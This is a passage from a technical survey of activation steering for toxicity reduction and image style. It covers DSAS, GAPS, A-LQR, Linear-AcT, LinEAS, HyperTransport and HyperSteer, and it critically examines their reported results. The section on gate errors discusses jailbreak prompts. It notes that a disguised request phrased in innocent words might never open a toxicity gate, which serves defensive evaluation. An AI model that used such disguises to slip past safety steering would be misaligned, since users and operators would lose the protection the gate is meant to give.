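DSAS can also learn the gate and a LinEAS map at the same time. In each layer, backpropagation then adjusts the gate's parameters, $\theta_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, and the map's parameters, $\omega_\ell$ and $\beta_\ell$.

The LinEAS loss alone would not produce a useful gate. It only rewards making toxic sentences resemble non-toxic ones, so training would push every gate towards 1 and end up with ordinary LinEAS. The researchers add a second term, which penalises any change to the control sentences:

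$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_\ell \Delta_\ell + \gamma \sum_\ell \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left\lVert \hat{c}_{\ell i} - c_{\ell i} \right\rVert^2.$$

Here $\Delta_\ell$ is the Wasserstein term from LinEAS, $c_{\ell i}$ is the averaged activation of control sentence $i$ in the unmodified model, and $\hat{c}_{\ell i}$ is its activation in the steered model. The second term compares each sentence's activations in the two models directly, so it doesn't need to sort and pair the values.

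The weight $\gamma$ needs little tuning. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, values from 0.02 to 5 all gave toxicity rates between 12% and 13% at the same strength. The penalty nearly cancelled the intervention only at 50, where the rate was 23.1%, compared with 25.5% for the unsteered model.

### How much the gate helps

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues ran each method at strengths from 0 to 10 and plotted toxicity on the TET prompts against Wikipedia perplexity and MMLU accuracy. On all three models, adding DSAS to CAA, ITI or LinEAS reduced the damage to perplexity and accuracy at the same level of toxicity. CAA and ITI with DSAS even did better than LinEAS without it.

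The rival methods had different weaknesses. CAST's switch rarely came on with Gemma, so it hardly reduced toxicity at any strength but also did almost no harm. MERA improved on ITI everywhere. It roughly matched ITI with DSAS on one of Gemma's two curves but fell well behind it on the Qwen models. AlphaSteer did worst on Qwen2.5-7B, the model with the largest matrices, which the researchers attribute to overfitting.

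For each method, the table gives the lowest toxicity rate on TET among settings that raise perplexity by at most 5% and lower MMLU accuracy by at most 3%, both relative to the unsteered model.

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| MERA | 13.2% | 4.6% | 15.3% |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4% | 6.9% | 16.3% |
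| CAA | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| ITI | 16.5% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| ITI with DSAS | 11.8% | 3.2% | 13.8% |
| LinEAS | 9.8% | 6.5% | 15.6% |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 4.0% | 2.3% | 12.8% |
| LinEAS with DSAS, trained jointly (sigmoid gate) | 6.1% | 0.9% | 14.8% |

DSAS lowered the toxicity rate of every method it was added to, in the best case from 9.8% to 4.0%. Joint training did best on Gemma but barely helped on Qwen2.5-7B. A variant whose gate can exceed 1 was more consistent across the models.

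Plain CAA does surprisingly well in this comparison. It severely degraded DeepSeek-7B and Gemma when Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues applied it at every layer at its default strength. Here it acts on the attention outputs at a chosen strength, and on Gemma it gives a lower toxicity rate than any of the three conditional methods.

DSAS's lead over those rivals is less consistent than the paper claims. On Qwen2.5-7B, CAST beats every version of DSAS except the one with CAA, and it doesn't lower MMLU accuracy. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, both CAST and AlphaSteer narrowly beat the version of DSAS with ITI. DSAS also had more chances to come first, because the paper tests several versions of it and only one of each rival.

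Gating can't fix an intervention that does too much damage. When the researchers applied CAA to the feed-forward outputs of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the toxicity rate fell to zero, but perplexity rose above 100 and MMLU accuracy fell below 25%, both with and without DSAS. They had doubled the strength for DSAS, so even a gate value of 0.1 added a fifth of the default vector.

### The same gate in an image generator

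In an image generator, DSAS can compute a gate for each grid position, as it does for each token in a text. In the paper's opening illustration, a developer wants pears to appear whenever the subject is fruit. Ordinary steering adds a pear regardless of the prompt, while DSAS adds one only when the prompt is about fruit.

The quantitative experiment uses the one-step generator DMD2. For ethical reasons, the researchers blurred pictures of harmless things instead of suppressing unsafe ones. They chose six subjects, including bananas, castles and elephants. For each subject, the source set was 32 prompts about it, the target set was blurred versions of those prompts, and the control set was 32 unrelated prompts. They then tested CAA on 16 new prompts about the subject and 16 unrelated prompts.

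As the strength rose, CAA blurred pictures of the chosen subject and other pictures equally. DSAS made pictures of the chosen subject much blurrier and kept the others closer to the originals. However, its gate was better at selecting whole pictures than parts of them. The blur was concentrated on the banana in a few cases, but it usually spread over the rest of the picture too. This is not very surprising, because a classifier trained on averages over the whole grid never learns which positions contain the banana.

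### Gates for single units

When a DSAS gate opens, DSAS applies a fraction of the whole steering vector to the token. Some units of that vector may carry little information about toxicity, and others may already have a harmless value. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) adds two more gates that leave such units unchanged.

The first, a *separability gate*, is fixed in advance. For each unit, it uses the AUROC, the same measure of how well a unit detects a concept that AurA uses. A unit passes only if its AUROC is more than seven standard deviations from 0.5. For a unit that carries no information, the standard deviation is

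$$\sigma_0 = \sqrt{\frac{N_{\text{src}} + N_{\text{tar}} + 1}{12\, N_{\text{src}} N_{\text{tar}}}},$$

where $N_{\text{src}}$ and $N_{\text{tar}}$ are the numbers of source and target examples. With 700 of each, $\sigma_0$ is about 0.015, and only units with an AUROC below 0.39 or above 0.61 pass. With 32 of each, $\sigma_0$ is 0.073, and seven times that is 0.51. Even a perfect detector, with an AUROC of 1, is only 0.5 away from chance, so no unit could pass. At this setting the separability gate needs more data than DSAS, although a user could lower the threshold.

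The second, a *posterior gate*, is recomputed for every token. It treats a unit's source values and target values as two bell-shaped distributions and steers the unit only if the current activation is more likely under the source distribution. Suppose a unit averages 3 on toxic text and 1 on harmless text, with the same spread. The boundary is then at 2, so an activation of 2.5 gets steered and one of 1.5 doesn't. The gate doesn't limit how far the unit moves, so a strong vector can still push the 2.5 far below 1.

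The two gates multiply each other and the gate from CAST or DSAS:

$$a' = a + \lambda\, g(a)\, \left(m^{\text{sep}} \odot m^{\text{post}}(a)\right) \odot v,$$

where $g$ is the gate for the whole token, each $m$ is a list of zeros and ones with one entry per unit, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. All this takes only a few operations per unit.

Fereidouni and colleagues steered Gemma-3 4B and Qwen-3 1.7B at layer 15. They sampled ten continuations for each prompt from RealToxicityPrompts. They allowed the same 5% and 3% losses as the DSAS comparison, but scored MMLU by the probability of the correct answer.

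| Intervention | Toxic, Gemma-3 4B | Toxic, Qwen-3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 6.52% | 6.42% |
| CAST | 3.70% | 3.56% |
| CAST with both GAPS gates | 2.14% | 2.12% |
| DSAS | 3.52% | 4.06% |
| DSAS with the posterior gate only | 1.26% | 1.86% |
| DSAS with both GAPS gates | 0.48% | 2.32% |

The best result, 0.48% on Gemma, is less than a seventh of the rate with DSAS alone. The posterior gate accounts for most of the improvement, and on Qwen it works better without the separability gate. The posterior gate also beat a simpler gate, similar to the range check in Linear-AcT, that steers a unit whenever its activation lies within the usual source range. The simpler gate steers activations that are common in toxic text even if they are just as common in harmless text.

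CAST and DSAS perform about equally in this test, with one slightly ahead on each model. The test is a useful check because the team that ran it developed neither method. However, it steers only a single layer, so it doesn't capture the benefit of DSAS having a separate gate at every layer.

GAPS did less well at removing ordinary concepts. Averaged over seven concepts, including football, babies and churches, CAST and DSAS left 65% to 68% of the mentions that appeared without steering. The extra gates lowered this to between 49% and 61%, so even the best result removed only about half of the mentions.

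### Correcting towards a setpoint

*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) introduces A-LQR, a method that measures how far activations are from a target and corrects them in proportion, much as a thermostat measures a room's temperature and adjusts the heat. It therefore needs no classifier to decide when to intervene. A-LQR adapts the linear quadratic regulator, a standard tool for controlling machines. It treats the layers as successive time steps, the activations as the state of the machine, and the added vectors as the controls.

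At each layer $k$, the method takes the mean difference between non-toxic and toxic activations and splits it into a length $\mu_k$ and a direction $v_k$. The *setpoint*, or desired value along that direction, is $\lambda\mu_k$. The value that a token actually has is $v_k \cdot z_k$, where $z_k$ is its activation. The correction is

$$u_k = \left(\lambda\mu_k - v_k \cdot z_k\right) K_k v_k.$$

A correction at one layer changes the input to every later layer, so the best correction depends on how those layers will transform it. The matrix $K_k$ accounts for this. The regulator computes the matrices from the last layer backwards, minimising the weighted sum over all layers of the distance from the desired state and the size of the corrections.

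This requires a linear description of each layer. Transformer layers are not linear, but for small changes one can approximate a layer by its *Jacobian*, a matrix that gives the effect of each input on each output. The Jacobian could be completely different for every prompt. Skifstad and colleagues compared the main directions of 50 Jacobians per layer in Gemma 2 2B, on a scale from 0 to 1. Similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but only about 0.5 in middle layers, even for related prompts. They consider this close enough to compute the Jacobians once and reuse them for every prompt.

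The product $K_k v_k$ is then also a fixed vector. At run time, A-LQR is therefore a steering vector whose strength depends on how far the token is from the setpoint. With a setpoint of 6, a token at 2 gets a correction of 4 times the vector, and a token at 6 gets none. A token at 8 gets −2 times the vector, which pushes it back towards the toxic side. The formula has no test for whether the text is toxic, so it moves harmless tokens to the setpoint too.

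The paper reports that A-LQR reduces toxic outputs by a factor of about 30 to over 50, compared with 8 to 10 for typical baselines. The paper's results, converted here to toxic texts per 5,000, show a wider range.

| Model | Unsteered | Linear-AcT | A-LQR | Reduction by A-LQR | Perplexity of the text, unsteered → A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 220 | 155 | 2 | 110-fold | 8.89 → 11.88 |
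| Gemma 2 2B | 208 | 46 | 9 | 23-fold | 8.95 → 12.26 |
| Llama3-8B | 257 | 52 | 6 | 43-fold | 6.74 → 8.35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 163 | 39 | 6 | 27-fold | 8.30 → 9.01 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 186 | 157 | 11 | 17-fold | 8.61 → 8.83 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 282 | 122 | 56 | 5-fold | 7.65 → 7.89 |

Large ratios make the practical difference between methods look bigger than it is. If 200 of 5,000 texts are toxic, a tenfold reduction leaves 20 and a fiftyfold reduction leaves 4. That is a difference of only 16 texts in 5,000, although the second ratio is five times the first. The ratios are also unstable when so few toxic texts remain. Llama3-8B's 43-fold reduction would have been 86-fold with three fewer toxic texts.

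On Gemma 2 2B, a plain mean shift left 25 toxic texts and slightly lowered perplexity. A-LQR removed 16 more of them but raised perplexity by 37%. The perplexity increase was much smaller for the larger models. MMLU accuracy changed by no more than about a point for the first five models in the table.

The planning seems to help some models. The researchers tracked the same setpoint with a simpler controller that ignores how later layers respond. On Llama-3.2-1B, it removed as much toxicity as A-LQR, but perplexity rose to 192. On Qwen2.5-32B, it left 14 toxic texts, compared with 11 for A-LQR, at almost the same perplexity, so most of the benefit on that model probably came from the setpoint.

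The damage to harmless inputs is clearer when A-LQR makes models more truthful. On TruthfulQA, it raised the combined score for truthful and informative answers from 53% to 76% for Qwen2.5-14B and from 55% to 85% for Qwen2.5-32B. But accuracy on MMLU's exam questions fell by about seven points in both models. Those questions needed no correction, so a gate that turned steering off for them might have prevented the drop.

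A-LQR needs no training, but computing the Jacobians takes a lot of graphics memory, and users have to tune the two cost weights as well as $\lambda$. Skifstad and colleagues list both as limitations.

### When the gate is wrong

Every gate makes two kinds of mistake. It can stay low on a toxic input, so that the model may write toxic text as if unsteered, or it can open on a harmless input and cause the unnecessary damage it was supposed to prevent. With an on-off switch like CAST, either mistake has its full effect, while a gate value of 0.4 or 0.6 limits the size of the error.

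Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested their toxicity gates on 600 new human-labeled comments, half of them toxic. The classifiers classified 76% to 80% of them correctly. Their probabilities also roughly matched how often comments were toxic. For example, roughly 70% of comments with a gate value of about 0.7 were toxic.

When toxic text is rare, a gate with 80% accuracy opens mostly for harmless inputs. Suppose 40 of 1,000 inputs are toxic and the gate classifies 80% of each kind correctly. It then opens for 32 toxic inputs and 192 harmless ones, so six out of seven openings are false alarms. Toxicity would still fall a lot, and about 80% of harmless inputs would avoid most of the steering, which is far better than steering them all.

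DSAS does little harm if the training data contain no usable signal. As the researchers added more random noise to the activations used to train the classifiers, the gates drifted towards 0.5 for every input, and the results approached those of ordinary CAA at half strength.

Systematic labelling errors would be more serious. If annotators had labelled harmless African American English as toxic, the classifier could learn to recognise the dialect and confidently open the gate for it. Speakers of that dialect would then get the steered model while everyone else got the original. Neither tests with random noise nor average accuracy on comments labelled the same way can reveal this problem.

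Some evidence suggests that gates and setpoints carry over to unfamiliar text. The DSAS gates were trained on RealToxicityPrompts but also reduced toxicity on TET, whose prompts are longer and come from real conversations. The researchers also applied the gates to 2,000 online comments in which people had marked the toxic words. Within a toxic comment, a marked word had a higher gate value than an unmarked one 70% to 76% of the time, although the classifiers were trained without labels for single words. A-LQR also transferred from RealToxicityPrompts to the Jigsaw comments, where it lowered Llama3-8B's toxicity rate from 7.18% to 0.24%. The Jigsaw test is probably easier, because the toxic texts in both collections are mostly open abuse.

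The effect of DSAS on disguised prompts is harder to judge. TET includes jailbreaks, but the published rates combine them with the other prompts. With the best version of DSAS, Qwen2.5-7B still gave a toxic reply to about one TET prompt in ten, and these could be the disguised ones. One printed example asks for an obscene blog post and tells the model to begin with a polite apology. The gate was high on the obscene parts, but these were explicit. The gate might not open at all for a prompt that makes the same request in innocent words.

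A gate computed at every token can turn on the intervention partway through a reply, even if a disguised prompt didn't trigger it at the start. The gate also depends on the words the model has just written, and abuse in a reply is usually undisguised, so the gate can open after the first insult. A switch that depends only on the prompt would stay off for the whole reply.

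## Giving a whole image a style or theme

Affine maps can make a language model less abusive, and they can also make an image generator produce watercolours instead of its ordinary pictures. In an image generator, though, a unit has a separate activation at every position of the grid, and the unit's map changes all of them in the same way.

### One map for every position

Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues fit each unit's map to averages over the grid, but during generation they apply it to the activation $a_p$ at each position $p$:

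$$a'_p = \omega a_p + \beta.$$

If this happens at every position, the average over the grid changes in the same way, from $\bar a$ to $\omega \bar a + \beta$. A map fitted to averages therefore has the intended effect on the average. The difference between two positions $p$ and $q$ becomes

$$a'_p - a'_q = \omega\,(a_p - a_q),$$

so $\beta$ cancels out. The map can strengthen or weaken a contrast that is already in the layer, but it can't create a new one.

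Suppose a unit has an activation of 5 in the half of the picture with the wolf and 1 in the half with only snow. The map $0.8a + 2$ changes these to 6 and 2.8. The average rises from 3 to 4.4, and the difference between the halves shrinks from 4 to 3.2. Placing a robot in the snow would require a larger $\beta$ there than on the wolf, but the map adds the same $\beta$, here 2, across the whole picture.

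A style doesn't need to be placed this way, because brushstrokes, neon light or a faded palette usually cover the whole picture. Its effect can still vary across the image, because later layers combine the change with what is already at each position. The same watercolour map could soften the wolf's outline and put a wash of colour in the sky.

### Turning a style up and down

Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues tested Linear-AcT on their two four-step generators. In Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), they changed all normalisation layers of the U-Net. In FLUX.1 Schnell, which uses a transformer, they changed the output of most residual layers.

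The source set consisted of 2,048 captions from COCO, a public collection of captioned photographs. The target set consisted of the same captions plus style tags written by a Llama model. The tags covered six styles: anime, art nouveau, cyberpunk, impressionism, sketch and watercolour. The method needs no example pictures, because the generator's own activations show how it responds to the tags.

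They then generated images from 512 other captions. On SDXL, the share of images that CLIP classified as showing the style rose from about 12% to about 95% at a strength of 1. The images kept about 80% of their similarity to the original caption. On both generators, the style appeared most often at a strength of 1 and was weaker at lower strengths. SDXL's guidance setting offers less control, because low values tend to remove the content of the picture.

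Keeping 80% of the CLIP similarity may mean losing more than 20% of the match, because even a poor match scores well above zero. For example, the unsteered DMD2 images of Maiorca and colleagues score 0.204 against concepts they were not meant to show. A drop to 80% would take their caption score from 0.467 to 0.374, about a third of the way down to 0.204. Part of the drop is harmless, though, because a watercolour of a cat may match a plain caption less well than a photograph does, even if the cat is intact.

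The researchers also adapted ITI to images by training its classifier on grid averages and adding its vector at every position. ITI could control style too, but its best strength differed between models, at 2 on SDXL and 1 on FLUX. They judged that it exaggerated the styles and distorted the content, for example in cyberpunk versions of a cat on a laptop keyboard.

### The pink elephant

Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues also tested whether Linear-AcT can remove things that the prompt excludes. One prompt describes a plate of rice, beans, broccoli and meat, with a pink elephant missing, but the unsteered SDXL image shows a prominent pink elephant. This is probably because captions rarely list what a picture does not show, so the model has few examples of what "missing" means. SDXL also accepts a *negative prompt*, a separate list of things to avoid, but the researchers found that unwanted concepts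 still tended to appear even with one.

They added a request for a pink elephant to ordinary captions to make the source set, and used the unchanged captions as the target set. They did the same for a white bear and a gorilla. For the test, a language model added phrases such as "without a pink elephant" to 512 new captions. In the example, the elephant gradually disappears as the strength rises from 0 to 1.

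Using the same map everywhere is less of a problem when removing an object than when adding one. The map can turn down the units that represent the elephant wherever it is in the picture. But it also changes those units on the broccoli, which can make the rest of the picture worse.

Across the three concepts, Linear-AcT removed more of the unwanted animal than ITI while preserving more of the picture. ITI needed such a high strength that the images lost all their original content. But this is a fairly easy test of removal, because a picture of a plate of food makes sense without an elephant. Removing the plate while keeping the food would be harder.

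### A robot theme from 32 sentences

LinEAS, which trains the maps of all layers together, needs far fewer examples. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues used it on the one-step generator DMD2, changing all normalisation layers. They trained the maps for 1,000 steps on 32 source and 32 target prompts. The styles were the same as in the AcT experiment, apart from impressionism.

The average CLIPScore against the style was 0.30 for LinEAS and about 0.29 for Linear-AcT, and the two methods' images were about equally similar to the unsteered ones. In the user study, participants chose LinEAS 63.3% of the time, Linear-AcT 24.4% and ITI 12.4%. LinEAS's lead is well beyond the margins of error of about 6 to 7 percentage points, but the study covered only 20 prompts and five styles.

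The comparison also used only 32 examples per set, whereas the original experiment gave Linear-AcT 2,048 captions. In the toxicity tests, LinEAS lost most of its advantage when the other methods had more data. The same may be true for images, so the user study mainly supports using LinEAS when few examples are available.

The researchers trained maps for seven more themes, including Salvador Dalí, fantasy, a child's painting and robots. A larger Gemma model wrote 32 sentences for each theme. The paper shows the results for two prompts, "A wolf tracking prey" and "A caterpillar crawling on a leaf", at strengths from 0 to 1.

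The "Robots" map gives the whole picture a robot theme rather than placing one robot beside the wolf. A robot might still appear if the later layers turn the theme into one, but the user can't control this with the map. The only evidence for these seven themes is printed examples, since the published scores and the user study cover the five styles.

### Removing a concept, and reversing the map

The final version of LinEAS focuses more on removing concepts from images. The removal tests, which Maiorca describes in his thesis, again used DMD2, 32 prompts per set and 1,000 training steps, but without the sparsity penalty.

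LinEAS removed concepts about as well as ITI and Linear-AcT, but its images stayed closer to the unsteered ones. This result is narrower than the one in the final paper's abstract, where Rodriguez and colleagues claim that LinEAS outperforms existing steering methods at both removing and adding concepts in one-step generators.

The thesis also reports that users preferred LinEAS 63.3% of the time. The first version's study of styles reported the same figure and also used five concepts, so this is probably the same study. If so, the figure doesn't measure how well people think LinEAS removes a concept.

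The same tests showed that a removal map can also add the concept when run backwards. The inverse of $T(a) = \omega a + \beta$ is

$$T^{-1}(a) = \frac{a - \beta}{\omega}.$$

A removal map of $0.5a + 1$, for example, turns an activation of 4 into 3, and its inverse, $2a - 2$, turns 3 back into 4. Maiorca speculates that inverting the map works because the activation space has a strong structure. The inversion should work for single units, because a map that takes activations with the concept to activations without it must do the opposite in reverse. It is less obvious that the reversed maps of many layers still work together and produce a good picture. The inverse also becomes unstable when $\omega$ is small, because a multiplier of 0.05 becomes 20.

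### Predicting the map

HyperTransport, which Maiorca and colleagues published in May 2026, avoids fitting a new map for each style. It uses a *hypernetwork*, a network that outputs the parameters of another network or intervention. Here, it outputs $\omega$ and $\beta$ for every unit that the map changes.

The input is a description of the concept, which CLIP turns into a vector. If there are several sentences, the method averages their vectors:

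$$e_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{CLIP}(x_i), \qquad (\omega_c, \beta_c) = H(e_c).$$

The hypernetwork $H$ is a plain feed-forward network with about six million parameters when used with DMD2. The map covers 256 normalisation layers, some with more than a thousand units. To keep $H$ small, the researchers reuse most of it for every layer and give it a learned code that identifies the layer.

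Each training step works as follows:

1. Pick a concept and take some of its sentences as the description.
2. Compute the map $H(e_c)$ from the description.
3. As in LinEAS, compare the activations of neutral prompts under this map with those of concept prompts in the unmodified generator.
4. Use the error to adjust $H$, not this one map.

Because one hypernetwork handles hundreds of concepts, it has to learn how a concept's position in CLIP's space relates to the change required in the generator. If this relation is regular enough, it also holds for concepts outside the training set.

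LinEAS minimises squared differences between the sorted activations, while HyperTransport minimises absolute differences. HyperTransport reports that absolute differences work better, but its own comparison shows a trade-off. On DMD2, they raised the concept score from 0.271 to 0.280 but lowered the score for the original caption from 0.437 to 0.416.

### What counts as an unseen concept

A language model helped produce 777 concepts in ten categories, such as art techniques, colour treatments, historical periods and individual artists. The largest category has 124 settings, such as "underwater" and "neon alley". The list includes "cybernetic style" but not robots. The language model also wrote 32 image prompts for each concept.

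The researchers trained the hypernetwork on 610 of the concepts and tested it on the other 167. Most of the effect carried over to the unseen concepts. On DMD2, the average concept score was 0.295 for training concepts and 0.280 for unseen ones, compared with 0.204 without steering.

Some of the unseen concepts may not be very new, however, because a random split can put one concept in the training set and its near-duplicate in the test set. The list contains "cyberpunk", "cyberpunk aesthetic", "cyberpunk era" and "cyberpunk lighting", and "mannerism" and "psychedelic" each appear in two categories. Near-duplicates are unlikely to explain the whole result, because many test concepts were far from all training concepts in CLIP's space.

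### Speed and quality

The table compares HyperTransport with other methods on the 167 test concepts. The second generator, Nitro-1-PixArt, is a one-step transformer. All scores are CLIP similarities, and all steering methods use a strength of 1. The four older methods had to fit a separate map for each test concept.

| Method | Time per new concept, DMD2 | Caption score, DMD2 | Concept score, DMD2 | Caption score, Nitro | Concept score, Nitro |
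|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | – | 0.467 | 0.204 | 0.440 | 0.213 |
| CAA | 641 s | 0.285 | 0.275 | 0.334 | 0.254 |
| ITI | 1,290 s | 0.305 | 0.275 | 0.279 | 0.254 |
| Linear-AcT | 775 s | 0.355 | 0.322 | 0.391 | 0.265 |
| LinEAS | 936 s | 0.431 | 0.278 | 0.398 | 0.264 |
| HyperTransport | 0.26 s | 0.416 | 0.280 | 0.390 | 0.266 |
| Prompting | – | 0.446 | 0.262 | 0.416 | 0.261 |

HyperTransport computes a map for DMD2 in 0.26 seconds, about 3,600 times faster than LinEAS. Its concept scores are nearly the same as LinEAS's, but it preserves slightly less of the original caption.

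The 0.26 seconds don't include training the hypernetwork, which took about 64 GPU-hours (eight hours on eight H100 processors). Fitting LinEAS separately to all 610 training concepts would take about 170 GPU-hours. By that estimate, HyperTransport saves computing time once someone needs more than about 230 concepts. For a developer with a fixed list of ten styles, LinEAS takes less computing time, but at fifteen minutes per map it is too slow when a user is waiting.

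The times for the simpler methods are longer than they need to be because the researchers fitted these methods layer by layer, each time with the earlier interventions in place, to make them stronger. CAA usually requires only one run through the examples.

Linear-AcT has by far the highest concept score on DMD2, at 0.322, but its images also lose much more of the original caption's content than those from LinEAS or HyperTransport. At a lower strength, it might have kept more of that content and still matched their concept scores, so testing each method at one strength is not enough to rank them. On Nitro, the three methods are almost indistinguishable.

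Prompting preserves the original caption best on both generators. Its concept score is clearly lower than HyperTransport's on DMD2 (0.262 against 0.280) but only slightly lower on Nitro (0.261 against 0.266). By these scores, steering gives a somewhat stronger style but preserves less of the content. In one printed example, the microscope named in the prompt disappears when a "cosmic aesthetic" map is applied.

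### The two-to-one preference over prompting

In the user study, people chose HyperTransport over prompting in 70% of their decided answers on each generator. Counting each undecided answer as half a vote for each method lowers that share to 60%. A vision-language model judged many more pairs, and HyperTransport's share of its decided answers was 69.5% on DMD2 and 63.0% on Nitro.

Prompting preserved the original content better than steering did. Across both generators, people judged 54.7% of the prompted images and 41.8% of the steered ones to be faithful to the original prompt.

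The vision-language model compared only pairs in which both images had passed this first test. The appendix shows that the human comparisons also included pairs that had failed, although the main results table describes them as limited to passing pairs. In 60 of the human comparisons, only the prompted image had kept its content. People still chose the steered image 22 times and the prompted one 10 times, because the question was only about style. Someone who wants a particular subject in a particular style needs both, and the study doesn't report how often each method achieves both.

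### Steering with one sentence or a picture

The comparisons with prompting used all 32 sentences for each concept, but a visitor to a website would probably type only one. With one sentence, HyperTransport scored 0.441 for the caption and 0.251 for the concept on DMD2. Prompting did better on both, scoring 0.446 and 0.262. The website could ask a language model to expand the visitor's request into 32 sentences, but the visitor would then wait longer.

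The older methods worked less well with a single example. LinEAS overfitted, reaching a concept score of 0.307 while its caption score fell to 0.328. CAA and ITI barely changed the images.

Because CLIP puts pictures and text in the same space, HyperTransport can also take a picture as its description. A user could supply a painting and ask for a wolf in that style without describing the style in words. Maiorca and colleagues tested this with 32 reference images per concept and a hypernetwork trained only on text. The caption score fell slightly, from 0.416 to 0.402, and the concept score stayed about the same, at 0.283. The vision-language model judged the results better than prompting in 39.6% of comparisons and worse in 23.5%.

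The reverse did not work. When a hypernetwork trained on pictures was given text, it reached a concept score of 0.351, but its caption score dropped to 0.237, so little of the original content can have survived. Evidently, CLIP's text and picture vectors are not fully interchangeable.

CLIP was also a better source of descriptions than encoders trained only on text. For unseen concepts, the hypernetworks that used CLIP reached concept scores of 0.268 to 0.271, compared with 0.230 to 0.258 for those that used text encoders. CLIP probably did better because it also learned from pictures, although scoring with CLIP may favour the hypernetworks that used it.

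The 61 artists on the list include living ones, and Maiorca and colleagues warn that people could use the method to imitate an artist's style without consent.

### The counterpart for text

A hypernetwork can do the same for language models. In *HyperSteer*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained one to turn an instruction, such as a request to use C programming syntax, into a steering vector. They added the vector to Gemma 2's residual stream at layer 20 for every token.

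HyperSteer needs more resources than HyperTransport. Its hypernetwork is a language model made from a copy of Gemma, so it can be about as large as the model it steers. Training used about 16,000 instructions, each with 72 user prompts and examples of the desired replies. HyperTransport doesn't need prompts paired with desired replies, because it only compares sets of activations.

In the simplest version, the vector depends only on the instruction. In the best version, the hypernetwork also takes as input the activations that the user's prompt produces in Gemma, so the same instruction can give different vectors for different prompts. A language model gave each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for following the user's prompt, following the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any one is low.

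| Method | Gemma 2 2B, unseen instructions | Gemma 2 2B, training instructions | Gemma 2 9B, unseen instructions | Gemma 2 9B, training instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.762 | 0.731 | 1.091 | 1.075 |
| ReFT-r1, one trained vector per instruction | – | 0.509 | – | 0.630 |
| HyperSteer, instruction only | 0.373 | 0.512 | 0.633 | 0.751 |
| HyperSteer, instruction and user's prompt | 0.608 | 0.742 | 0.934 | 1.091 |

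The best version of HyperSteer scores higher on unseen instructions than ReFT-r1, the strongest earlier steering method on this test, scores on instructions it was trained for. The abstract's claim that HyperSteer performs on par with prompting is true only for instructions from the training set. Prompting is still clearly better on unseen instructions, which are the main reason to use a hypernetwork. More data might narrow the gap, since the score rose steadily each time the number of training instructions was multiplied.

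Letting the vector depend on the user's prompt raised the score for unseen instructions from 0.373 to 0.608 on the smaller model. HyperTransport works like the simpler version, in which the vector does not depend on the prompt, because its map depends on the style but not on the picture. A map that also depended on the picture might be less likely to remove an object such as a microscope, but Maiorca and colleagues did not test this.

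Sun and colleagues list the cost of training and the small range of models among their limitations. They tested only two sizes of one model family.

### Global concepts and one-step generators

Maiorca and colleagues say that HyperTransport inherits two limits from the affine maps it predicts. One is that a map fitted for a single pass may not suit many denoising steps. Linear-AcT worked on two generators with four steps, but those experiments don't cover generators that take dozens. They suggest giving the hypernetwork the current step as an extra input, so that it could predict a different map for each step.

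The other limit is that the same map applies everywhere in the picture. Computing the map faster doesn't change this, so the researchers chose only concepts that apply to the whole image. They say local edits would need separate changes for different positions or changes to *cross-attention*, the part of the generator that connects positions in the picture with words in the prompt. *CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues, 2026) changes cross-attention, using steering vectors intended for particular objects as well as styles.

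## Comparison with prompts, guided decoding and small adapters

A developer who wants a politer chatbot or a robot-themed picture can also write a better prompt, adjust the model's output at each step, or train a small adapter. Steering is only worth the extra effort if it does something these alternatives can't, or does the same thing with fewer resources.

### Reweighting the next token

PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models, 2019) was an early way to guide a frozen language model with a small classifier. Before each new token, it backpropagated the classifier's score to the stored activations of the earlier tokens, shifted them to improve the score, and recomputed the next token's probabilities. PPLM is therefore also a kind of activation steering, but backpropagating for every token makes it slow.

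DExperts (2021) works only with the logits of the next token. It uses two extra language models, an *expert* fine-tuned on non-toxic text and an *anti-expert* fine-tuned on toxic text, and adds their difference to the main model's logits:

$$z' = z + \alpha\,(z_{\text{expert}} - z_{\text{anti}}).$$

Suppose the main model gives "idiot" a logit of 3 and "friend" a logit of 2. If these were the only options, the probability of "idiot" would be 73%. The expert gives the two words logits of 0.5 and 2, and the anti-expert gives them 3.5 and 1.5. With $\alpha = 1$, the new logits are 0 for "idiot" and 2.5 for "friend", and the probability of "idiot" falls to 8%.

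The computer has to run three networks for each token, although the extra two can be smaller than the main one. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) proposes another method that acts on the output scores. Such methods can work where a provider lets customers adjust the output probabilities but not the activations.

### Guidance and negative prompts

Image generators use a similar formula for guidance. At each denoising step, the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt ($\epsilon_c$) and once without it ($\epsilon_\varnothing$), and the program exaggerates the difference:

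$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + w\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing).$$

With $w = 1$, this is the prediction for the prompt. A common setting, $w = 7.5$, multiplies the prompt's effect by 7.5. A negative prompt replaces $\epsilon_\varnothing$ with the prediction for the unwanted content, so each step moves away from that content and towards the prompt.

If $w = 1$, the negative prompt cancels out of the formula. Distilled generators often run without guidance to avoid computing a second prediction, so neither the guidance weight nor the negative prompt can control them. This is one reason to look for other controls on one-step generators.

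### LoRA, ReFT and Concept Sliders

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds a trained correction to a frozen weight matrix $W$,

$$W' = W + mBA,$$

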